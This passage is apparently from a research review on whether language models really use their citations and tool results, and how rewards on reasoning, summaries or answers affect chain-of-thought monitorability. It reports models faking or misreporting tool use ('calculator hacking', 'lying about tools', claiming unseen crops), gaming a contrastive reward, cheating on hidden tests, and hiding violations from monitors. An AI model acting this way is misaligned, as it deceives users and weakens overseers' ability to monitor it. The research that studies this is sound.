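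Abbas and colleagues then tried standard support checkers on the answers. The checkers did no better than chance at telling which answers came from memory and which from the passages, even though the passages cited for answers from memory contained a different number from the answer. The researchers explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written. That is plausible for unaltered passages, where there would be no contradiction to find, but it can't explain this result.

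Experiments on a model's internal activations suggest how a citation can fail to match the answer it accompanies. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, each with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They then copied activations between the two runs to see which ones controlled the citation. The citation depended in large part on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital, also appeared in the document.

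Strengthening the parts of the network involved in citing restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the accuracy of the answers. The model can therefore add or omit citations largely independently of its answer. This does not show that it ignored the documents. The main experiments also covered only questions that a single fact could answer.

### Why reliance is hard to reward

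Khan and Bhuyan suggest using their test in training, with a penalty whenever a citation follows a planted phrase. The test needs no judge model, but they always put the phrase at the end of a passage, so a model could learn to ignore the last few words. A model could also pass by answering from memory and citing the right passage afterwards.

Another option is to detect answers from memory by comparing the model's probabilities with and without the passages. The best signals that Abbas and colleagues tried were clearly better than chance, but more than half of the answers they flagged had come from the passages. The signals mostly detect what a model already knows. Of 220 answers that one model could have given from memory, 191 still followed the altered passage.

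Rewarding a model for following altered passages would encourage it more directly to use its sources, but it would also teach the model to repeat errors such as a 1967 release date for the iPhone. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave a better response by reporting the date in the passages, citing them, and adding that the date looked wrong.

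## Tool calls whose results may go unused

A tool call is harder to fake than a citation, which is only text and can be added after the model has settled on an answer. When a model runs a program, searches the web or crops a picture, the software records the request and puts the real result into the model's context. A checker can use this record to confirm that the call took place, so a tool call seems like an ideal fact to check.

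The record of a tool call doesn't show whether the call was the right one or whether the model used the result. A model could look up the Columbia River's flow at The Dalles when it needs the flow at the mouth, or look up the right figure and then answer from memory.

The best evidence comes from models that answer questions about pictures. These models can crop and enlarge part of a picture, then continue reasoning with the crop in view. An experimenter can easily check whether the crop contains the right object, and can swap the crop for another to see what changes.

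### Right answers, wrong crops

In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that other groups had trained to crop pictures, on V*, which asks about small objects in high-resolution pictures. GPT-4o judged whether each crop clearly showed anything the question mentioned, and a response passed if at least one crop did. Of the responses with correct answers, only 57% from DeepEyes and 43% from Pixel-Reasoner passed.

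The test was also lenient. Answering a question about the relative position of two objects requires seeing both, but a crop showing only one would pass. A crop of half the picture could also pass if the object was still clear.

A model that answers correctly after a bad crop may not be guessing, because it still has the whole picture and may have found the object there. But Hou and colleagues point out that it can also pick up clues from the answer options. In both cases, the evidence did not come from the crop. DeepEyes's training did little to encourage careful cropping, because it gave a bonus for any tool call that accompanied a right answer, regardless of where the crop fell.

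### Rewarding relevant crops

Hou and colleagues trained their own 7-billion-parameter model, CodeV, with a reward for the content of its crops. CodeV writes short Python programs that crop, rotate or otherwise process the picture. Its reward is

$$R = \lambda_{\text{acc}}\,r_{\text{acc}} + \lambda_{\text{tool}}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t$$

where *r*_acc is the score for the answer, *n* is the number of tool calls and *r*ₜ is the score for the output of call *t*. The weight on the tool calls is smaller than the weight on the answer.

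A judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scores each output. It is given the question and the output, but not CodeV's code or reasoning, and judges whether the output contains any evidence that helps answer the question. A crop that shows one of two relevant objects passes. A very large crop in which the object is barely visible should fail, and obvious misuse, such as saving and reopening the picture for no reason, lowers the reward. On questions that don't require searching the picture, a tool call adds almost no reward, so training gives CodeV no incentive to make one. Hou and colleagues first tried judging the code and reasoning directly, but found this unreliable and expensive.

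Because the tool score is an average, CodeV can't raise it by adding crops of the same quality. But the judge can't check whether CodeV described a crop correctly, or even mentioned it. The reward also has no equivalent of the link check for search agents, which requires the checked facts to connect to the answer.

The table shows the percentage of all questions each model answered correctly and the percentage it answered correctly with at least one relevant crop. HR-Bench 8K uses larger pictures than V*. Thyme is another model that can run code on pictures.

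| Model | V*, correct | V*, correct with relevant crop | HR-Bench 8K, correct | HR-Bench 8K, correct with relevant crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6 | 34.1 | 68.5 | 7.6 |
| DeepEyes | 84.8 | 49.7 | 69.1 | 6.7 |
| Thyme | 82.7 | 7.0 | 71.2 | 1.2 |
| CodeV | 84.8 | 68.0 | 71.3 | 13.3 |

CodeV had a relevant crop for about 80% of its correct answers on V*, but for only 19% on HR-Bench 8K. It answered no more V* questions correctly than DeepEyes, even though its crops were much better. Thyme's figures were low for a different reason. It called a tool in fewer than 10% of its responses, and often wrote as if it had cropped the picture without running any code. Checking the record of tool calls reveals this more readily than checking the text alone.

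Compared with rewarding only the answer, rewarding the crops raised average accuracy from 67.5% to 69.7% on tests of perception and from 51.2% to 54.2% on tests of reasoning. With GPT-5-nano as the judge, accuracy rose only to 68.7% and 52.4%, so a good part of the gain depended on the choice of judge. The comparison covers only accuracy, and CodeV had also trained on 333,000 examples of tool use before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much of its better cropping came from the reward.

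Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FaithEyes*, argue that a reward is not enough, because the model also needs to know when a crop has missed. In their method, the model judges its own crops. After each tool call, a second copy of the model sees only the question and the crop, decides whether the crop helps, and gives a reason. The software adds this verdict to the first copy's context and discards any crop judged unhelpful. The verdicts also set the reward for tool use:

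$$r_{\text{tool}} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{fail}} + n_{\text{unhelpful}}}{n_{\text{tool}}}$$

The three counts are failed calls, unhelpful calls and all calls. If a model makes two crops and one misses the object, it gets a score of 0.5, which has a weight of 0.2 in the total reward.

Wang and colleagues retrained the model without each part in turn. The last two columns show how many of the correct answers that involved cropping had at least one helpful crop, as judged by a much larger model. For this comparison, the researchers kept the crops that the software would normally discard.

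| Version | Average accuracy on visual search | Helpful crop, V* | Helpful crop, HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.4% | 86.7% | 53.1% |
| Verdicts affect only the reward | 77.8% | 78.8% | 15.7% |
| Verdicts appear only in the context | 78.1% | 75.5% | 9.8% |
| Neither | 76.1% | 72.2% | 4.6% |

Each part helped, but combining them helped far more on the larger pictures. On HR-Bench 8K, the share of correct answers with a helpful crop rose by 48 percentage points, while average accuracy across the three visual search tests rose by only 3.3 points. The model could evidently answer many of these questions without a helpful crop.

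The model doesn't seem to have learned to approve everything when grading itself, since using the much larger model as the judge in training raised the HR-Bench 8K figure only to 56.2% and barely changed accuracy. Even including the judging, FaithEyes used fewer tokens than CodeV on HR-Bench 8K, averaging 14,269 per question compared with 31,088, because it made fewer crops and discarded the bad ones.

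Wang and colleagues also found that when the model received the tool reward only for correct answers, up to 18% of its code failed to run, and it eventually stopped using tools. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with search agents, which did worse when they received credit for facts despite a wrong answer. The results may differ because bad calls had different consequences. If a wrong answer cancels the tool reward, broken code in that response carries no extra penalty.

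### Changing the crop

Even when a crop is relevant, the model may not have used it. Hou and colleagues tested this on V* by masking every crop a model received, replacing it with random noise or a different part of the picture, or removing it. The table gives the range across these four changes.

| Model | Reasoning changed | Later tool calls changed | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Reasoner | 17–40% | 3–18% | 1–4% |
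| DeepEyes | 3–6% | under 1% | 5–6% |
| CodeV | 79–90% | 24–51% | 8–10% |

The DeepEyes result is strong evidence that the model's tool calls were decorative. When it requested a crop and received noise, it reasoned exactly as before in about 97% of cases. CodeV clearly reacted to what it received, which Hou and colleagues take as evidence that it relies on its tools. But its answer stayed the same more than 90% of the time, and it often stopped using the crop and answered in some other way, so the crop was rarely essential.

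That doesn't mean CodeV ignored the intact crops. It could still look at the whole picture, just as a model in the river test can still read the original table when it stays in the prompt. Truncation tests have the same weakness, because the model can still see the picture wherever its reasoning is cut off.

In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models correctly report what is in a crop. They replaced each model's first crop on V* with either one centred on the object or a random one without it, then checked whether the model claimed to see the object in its next piece of reasoning.

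| Model | Denied seeing an object that was there | Claimed to see an object that was not there | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 55.2% |

DeepEyes nearly always labeled the object present and CodeV nearly always labeled it absent, so both were only slightly more accurate than chance. CodeV did much the same with its own crops, labeling the object absent in 84.1% of those that contained it, even though its training had rewarded it for finding the object. The earlier test showed that CodeV's reasoning changed with the crop, but not that the reasoning described the crop correctly.

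CodeV's reward helps explain how this habit could persist through training. The judge isn't shown the reasoning, so CodeV isn't penalized for denying what is in a good crop. If it then makes a second good crop, its average tool score stays at the maximum. The habit may come from CodeV's initial training examples, many of which showed a second crop correcting the first.

Zhao and colleagues also repeated the training of DeepEyes and tested the model as it trained. At first, the model claimed to see the object in 51.7% of the crops that lacked it, and by the end it did so in all of them. Over the same period, its accuracy on V* without any tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. The model was getting better at answering from the whole picture, but its statements about the crops stopped indicating whether the object was there.

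### What the tool adds

If models improve this much without the tool, some of the progress credited to tool use must come from elsewhere. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* They trained two models to crop pictures, rewarding only the answer, and tested each with and without the tool at 21 points during training. Qwen3-VL-8B had already been trained with the tool before the study, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B had not.

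At any point in training, the change in accuracy with the tool has two parts:

$$f_{\text{with}}(t) = f_{\text{without}}(t) + \Delta_{\text{tool}}(t)$$

The first part is the change in accuracy without the tool, and the second is the change in the tool's advantage. For example, suppose a model starts at 50% both with and without the tool, and later reaches 60% without it and 64% with it. The change with the tool is 14 points, of which ten come from general improvement and four from the tool. To summarise a whole training run, Ma and colleagues added up the sizes of the two parts over time and calculated the tool's share:

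$$S_{\text{tool}} = \frac{\int |\Delta_{\text{tool}}(t)|\,dt}{\int |f_{\text{without}}(t)|\,dt + \int |\Delta_{\text{tool}}(t)|\,dt}$$

The share was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL. The formula ignores whether a change was up or down, so the 0.22 does not mean that the tool produced 22% of the improvement. Qwen3-VL improved faster without the tool than with it, so the tool became less of an advantage during training.

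Models trained without the cropping tool reached about the same accuracy as models trained with it but tested without it. Qwen2.5-VL reached 64.4% when trained without the tool and 63.6% when trained with it. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 67.8% and 68.1%. This supports treating the gains in accuracy without the tool as general improvement rather than a side effect of practice with cropping.

A tool can also turn right answers into wrong ones, so a net gain of five correct answers might come from correcting eight and spoiling three. During training, the tool spoiled fewer and fewer of both models' answers, but the number it corrected levelled off for one model and fell for the other. Some decline was inevitable, because a better model leaves fewer wrong answers to correct, and those are harder. Even so, the models mainly learned to avoid errors caused by the tool.

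Ma and colleagues then looked at questions that Qwen2.5-VL had failed without the tool both before and after training, and still failed with the tool available. In 99 of these cases, the model had called the tool:

- In 52, it cropped the wrong area.
- In 37, the crop contained enough evidence, but the model still answered wrongly.
- In 10, it cropped the right area, but the object was still hard to make out.

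A reward like CodeV's could help with the first group, but it would give the second group full credit for their crops even though the failure occurred in the unchecked step from crop to answer.

When the tool corrected an answer, two students and a judge model agreed that the crop explained the correction in 93% of cases for Qwen3-VL and 63% for Qwen2.5-VL. The tool therefore sometimes anchored the reasoning, but not often enough to account for most of the progress.

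*Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, by Helm and Gurevych (2026), found a similar split. Reinforcement learning without any tool raised Qwen2.5-VL's average accuracy on four sets of questions about pictures from 57.6% to 72.6%. The best earlier model with a tool had reached 76.1%. Training without a tool therefore achieved about 15 of the 18.6 points that model gained, although the two models had different training data.

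### Rewarding a model for using the crop

Helm and Gurevych also devised a reward that comes close to paying for causal use. It applies only when the final answer is right, and it needs no labels showing where the object is:

1. The model crops the picture, continues its reasoning and answers.
2. A program makes a substitute crop that overlaps the original only slightly or not at all.
3. The program calculates how likely the model would have been to write the same continuation after each crop.

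In its basic form, the reward is

$$r = \log\frac{2P}{P + P'}$$

where *P* is the probability of the continuation after the original crop and *P*′ is its probability after the substitute. If the crop made no difference, the two are equal and the reward is 0. If the continuation is four times as likely after the original, the reward is log 1.6, or about 0.47, and it can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69. The program only rescores existing text, which is much cheaper than generating a new response. In practice, it scores the text token by token, limits the effect of each token, and squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1.

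The method assumes that a crop was good if the answer was right, but Hou and colleagues' results make this doubtful. If a model crops the wrong area and describes it in detail, that description is still more likely after the original crop, so the reward is positive. The formula measures whether the text depends on the crop, which can be true even when the answer doesn't depend on it.

Helm and Gurevych compared this with a fixed bonus for calling the tool when the answer is right, as in DeepEyes. Besides the four ordinary sets of questions, they used pictures they made from grids of muffins and chihuahuas, which look alike from a distance. The model has to say what is in a numbered cell in one task and find the only muffin in the other. The second column shows results after further training on harder questions, with only the answer rewarded.

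| Training | Ordinary questions | Ordinary questions, further training | Numbered cell | Only muffin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 72.6% | 71.8% | 79.0% | 63.8% |
| Bonus for calling the tool | 74.8% | 75.9% | 86.6% | 70.8% |
| Contrastive reward | 75.4% | 77.1% | 83.7% | 63.0% |

The contrastive reward did slightly better on ordinary questions, but the plain bonus did better on both grid tasks. This fits poorly with the idea behind the method, because the grids were meant to test zooming directly. The grids do show that tools can help when a task requires them. With 256 cells in the picture, the model trained with the contrastive reward identified 71.5% of numbered cells with the tool and 58.3% without it, compared with 50% for guessing. Across the models, accuracy also closely followed how much of the right cell the crop covered.

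The models gamed the contrastive reward in several ways. When the substitute crops never overlapped the original, the model raised its score by writing more after the crop and repeating its earlier wording. Gradually increasing the overlap reduced this. Two other models, InternVL and Gemma, learned to tell the crops apart by the coordinates in the tool call instead of by the picture, so Helm and Gurevych kept the coordinates the same and changed only the picture. With this fix, the method did best on InternVL after further training, but it did poorly on Gemma, where the researchers couldn't complete that training.

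Zhao and colleagues changed the training questions instead. They suspected that models learn to ignore crops because they can answer so many training questions without them. Their model, FaithTwI, therefore trains on questions where seeing the right crop makes a difference:

$$\text{accuracy with picture and crop} - \text{accuracy with picture alone} \geq \delta$$

For example, if the model answers correctly in three of 12 attempts from the picture alone and in nine of 12 with the crop, the difference is 0.5. The program repeats this test during training and drops questions the model can now answer without the crop. A further reward favours answering without the tool when the model can do so reliably, but nothing checks the crops or the reasoning.

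FaithTwI's reports of whether the object was in the crop were correct 94.5% of the time, compared with 55.2% for CodeV's. Using its tool also raised FaithTwI's accuracy on HR-Bench 8K by 5.8 points, from 71.5% to 77.3%, while CodeV gained 1.1 points from its own tool.

It's less clear that choosing the questions made FaithTwI describe its crops correctly. With both the selection and the reward for answering directly removed, the model still got 91.9% right. Without the 1,000 worked examples it saw before reinforcement learning, it claimed to see the object in 96.3% of the crops that lacked it. In some of those examples, the first crop misses the object and the model tries again. The model learned the behaviour that the test measures from these examples, and mostly kept it through reinforcement learning.

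### Calculator hacking

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a related problem called "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, a commercial model, during ordinary use. In the rivers example, a model might use the browser to multiply 189,000 by 0.0283 and then present the flow as something it had looked up. The browser call would be real and the product correct, but the model would have found no source.

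A reward for using the browser could encourage this, because doing a sum in the browser would count as using it. This is only a possible explanation, since the study measures how often the behaviour occurs, not what causes it.

Williams and colleagues tried to predict such problems before release. They took the openings of real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and used a grader model to count each kind of misbehaviour. They forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4. The rate after release was 35.2, compared with 11.0 for GPT-5.2.

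This was the largest error among the 20 kinds of behaviour the researchers forecast. Most of it seems to have come from differences between the simulation and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. They suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies through a different system, a problem they have since fixed. They estimate that without such differences, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

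The same method did much better on a separate category called "lying about tools". It forecast 198.2 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, close to the actual rate of 206.8 and roughly three times the rate for GPT-5.2.

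## Whether to reward the private reasoning, a summary or the answer

A developer can use a record of tool calls to check some of a model's work without scoring its chain of thought. Most schemes that check claims do score text, and a developer can apply the same checker to the raw chain of thought, a summary written after it, or only the final answer.

Suppose a model working on the rivers question writes that the Columbia carries about 400,000 cubic feet per second. It then corrects this to the table's figure of 262,000 at the mouth and adds that the Ohio carries 258,000. Its summary repeats only the last two figures, and its answer is "the Columbia". A checker that reads the raw chain finds three claims, one of them false. The share of true claims is two thirds and the all-or-nothing score is 0, even though the model corrected the mistake. The summary gets full marks under either rule.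 The only claim to check in the answer is the name of the river.

Checking the raw chain is the only option that tests the steps as the model writes them. Ren and colleagues chose it for KnowRL because they wanted to supervise the reasoning, not just its outcome. But if the checker penalizes guesses that the model later withdraws, the model may learn to stop writing them down, and some corrections depend on having the guess written out. In the geometry problem that Du and colleagues describe, the useful self-check found a sign error in what the model had already written.

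Rewarding the summary instead of the private reasoning lets the model guess freely while it reasons and then commit to a short list of claims. But that list doesn't have to match the reasoning. A model that picked the Ohio River because big cities stand on it could still cite two accurate gauge readings in its summary.

Checking only the answer takes the least work, because answers are usually much shorter than chains of thought. But it doesn't penalize false statements in the reasoning, as when the model trained by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues falsely claimed to have verified a hospital's address.

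### The same checker in three places

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared rewarding the private reasoning, a summary and the answer in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. The team, from Peking University and the Chinese company Xiaomi, trained two small models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Some training questions came with a long web document. For others, the model had to answer from memory, while the checker used search results the model couldn't see. The training also included short factual questions and mathematics problems, a quarter of which had no answer.

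In the first condition, a judge model split the entire chain of thought into claims and checked each one. In the second, it checked only the final answer. In the third, the model reasoned freely and then condensed its reasoning into a summary for the judge to check. The reward for long answers was

$$R = r_{\text{claims}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{format}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{detail}}$$

The claim score is all-or-nothing. The format penalty applies to garbled or repetitive text. The detail penalty is 1 for a bare answer, 0.5 for one with some extra information and 0 for a detailed one.

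This reward favours short answers despite the detail penalty. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with 14 claims passes 49% of the time and one with six passes 74%. Even with the full 0.2 penalty for lack of detail, the shorter answer gets a higher average reward (0.54 against 0.49).

A whole chain of thought is much less likely to pass such an all-or-nothing test. If a chain has 50 claims and each has a 98% chance of passing, only 36% of chains would earn any reward. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of claims that were supported. Compared with the all-or-nothing score, this gave slightly better accuracy per claim but made little difference to how many answers were entirely right.

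Checking the whole chain helped on FACTS Grounding, where the model answers from a supplied document, and hurt on LongFact, where it answers open questions from memory. The paper reports these results only in a chart. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge mistook tentative or self-corrected steps for final claims. They didn't test this, but it fits the results, since a model has more to guess about when recalling facts than when reading them in a document. The judge's strictness may also have contributed. It was told to treat a claim as unsupported unless it could quote clear evidence, so a true claim that the search results didn't cover would fail.

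The next table compares the other two conditions. In FactScore, the model writes biographies from memory. Each cell gives the share of claims that were right, followed by the average number of claims per answer.

| Model and training | FACTS Grounding | FactScore | LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, before training | 85.2% of 14.2 | 19.1% of 19.7 | 84.7% of 23.3 |
| MiMo-7B, answer checked | 95.4% of 6.2 | 32.7% of 9.6 | 90.5% of 15.9 |
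| MiMo-7B, summary checked | 94.0% of 5.4 | 27.2% of 11.3 | 91.2% of 15.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 83.6% of 8.5 | 28.7% of 16.6 | 89.9% of 22.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, answer checked | 92.6% of 4.5 | 52.2% of 5.2 | 96.2% of 11.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, summary checked | 93.1% of 4.2 | 75.7% of 8.0 | 97.3% of 14.7 |

Training that checked the summary and training that checked the answer each made claims more accurate on every test and cut the number of claims by 32% to 69%. Choosing between them made little difference except on FactScore, where the choice had opposite effects on the two models. Qwen's claim accuracy was 75.7% when the summary was checked and 52.2% when the answer was checked, while MiMo's was 27.2% with the summary and 32.7% with the answer.

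Multiplying the two figures in a cell gives the number of correct claims per answer. On 100 FactScore questions, Qwen's count rose from 4.8 before training to 6.1 when the summary was checked, but fell to 2.7 when only the answer was checked. MiMo's count fell from 3.8 to 3.1 in both cases.

Qwen also became less cautious with the summary check. On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, it got 45.4% right and 28.9% wrong, compared with 41.2% right and 18.8% wrong when the judge saw only its answers. In both cases the reward for short questions depended only on the answer, so the difference is either an indirect effect of the summary check or chance.

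Wang and colleagues preferred the summary because whole-chain checks were expensive and inconsistent. On FACTS Grounding, checking only the answer raised the share of entirely correct answers from 35.0% to 82.3% for MiMo and from 47.1% to 82.4% for Qwen, which contradicts their description of the gains as marginal. With a checked summary, the share was 79.4% for both models. The evidence for preferring the summary therefore comes mostly from Qwen's biographies.

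Neither condition solved the problem of short answers. When the researchers rewarded the model for making as many claims as it had before training, it wrote more, but on all three tests it was less accurate than with any other method they compared.

### Facts and intentions

Developers also monitor chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test, and rewarding the content of that private reasoning can make it less informative to them. One reply is that checking facts is different from punishing stated intentions, because a checker that penalises a wrong figure for the Columbia River's flow does not reward the model for hiding a plan to guess what the grader wants.

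How well this reply works depends on how the scheme treats sentences that state no fact. Suppose the model writes that it will answer "the Ohio" because the answer key probably says so. Wang and colleagues' judge exempts sentences that need no source, such as opinions and questions, so it might exempt this one. Under Li and Ng's method and FaithRL, the model would lose reward for admitting what it was doing. Li and Ng's method would score the sentence 0, diluting the claim score, and FaithRL would score it −1 even in a chain with the right answer.

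Discouraging guesses also makes the reasoning harder to monitor. A reader who sees "About 400,000, I think" can tell that the model is recalling a figure and isn't sure of it. A chain of reasoning that contains only verified figures makes the model's process look more reliable than it is.

Wang and colleagues' experiment measured accuracy, not what a monitor could learn from the chains, so it can't settle the matter. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without fact checks on its reasoning, then compare how often a monitor catches each version misbehaving.

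Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, come close to this, although their reward doesn't check facts. It pays a model for reasoning that helps to predict its own output. For each question, the model writes *n* chains of thought *z* with outputs *o*, and the program calculates how likely each output would have been after every one of the chains:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log P(o_i \mid z_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} P(o_i \mid z_k)\right)\right]$$

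Here |*o*ᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens, and all the probabilities also depend on the question. Suppose there are two chains and the one-token answer "Ohio" has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the answer is equally likely after both chains, the reward is 0. The method also limits how far training can change the output that follows a given chain, which makes it harder for the model to develop a private code.

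Anwar and colleagues tried this on a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to cheat on programming tests and hide it. "Cheating" in the table means passing the tests the model could see but failing hidden ones.

| Training | Cheating | Passes hidden tests | Cheating the monitor catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new reward | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| New reward, no limit on change | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
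| New reward with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. Even so, the experiment shows that rewarding private reasoning can make it more informative, depending on what the reward measures. It doesn't show that rewarding true facts would have the same effect. Under this reward, a chain with an invented figure for the Columbia's flow gets the same score as one with the real figure if the answer follows equally well from both.

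### Rewards on the answer reach the reasoning too

Training still affects the chain of thought when the checker can't see it, because ordinary GRPO applies the answer's advantage to the reasoning as well. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can hide bad behaviour. First, a model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may learn to make its reasoning look safe too. Second, because the output depends on the text before it, safe-looking reasoning may lead to safe outputs more often, so training reinforces it.

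A flawed reward on the answer can have a similar effect. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, gave models an instruction and rewarded them for breaking it. In one task, they set a word limit in the prompt and rewarded answers that exceeded it. In the others, they rewarded biased judging and code that failed some of its tests. Across three models, an average of 87% of outputs broke the instruction, compared with 5% for models given the correct reward. A monitor reading the reasoning flagged only 18% of the violations. Some answers were three times the word limit, even though the reasoning before them was mainly about staying within it.

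Fact rewards on answers can be misspecified in less extreme ways, for example by favouring short or vague answers. Yan and Hewitt addressed misspecified rewards by having a language model infer from past responses what the reward actually favoured, then putting that description in the prompt during training. This raised their two measures of monitorability by 24 and 42 percentage points on average, because the models then mentioned the real goal in their reasoning.

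### What developers said in 2026

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, urged developers of the most advanced models to consider how their decisions affect monitoring. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* restated a commitment not to apply "optimization pressure directly to the CoTs of frontier reasoning models". As worded, the commitment has no exception for factual checks, so it would rule out a reward like KnowRL's. It would still allow rewards for checked answers or for a summary outside the chain of thought.

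Following such a rule takes careful engineering. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Anthropic reported that a technical error had let the reward function see the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate, much smaller error also affected Opus 4.6. Redwood Research suggests an inexpensive test for such errors, in which a developer alters only the chain of thought in a random sample of responses and checks whether the reward changes.

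Keeping the reward function away from the reasoning may not be enough either. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the model's reasoning was substantially less useful to monitors than that of earlier models, although the company was "fairly confident" that it had done no significant direct grading of the reasoning. Astra wrote shorter chains, and some were empty or nearly empty. It was also much better at changing its reasoning when asked to, for example by avoiding certain words. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was still investigating the cause.

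Later work suggests this is part of a trend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better pretraining can do more without writing any reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they write. The researchers expect monitoring to get harder as models become more capable. In December, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in the institute's tests. A checker that reads the raw chain of thought has the same problem as a monitor, because it can't test claims that a model no longer writes down.
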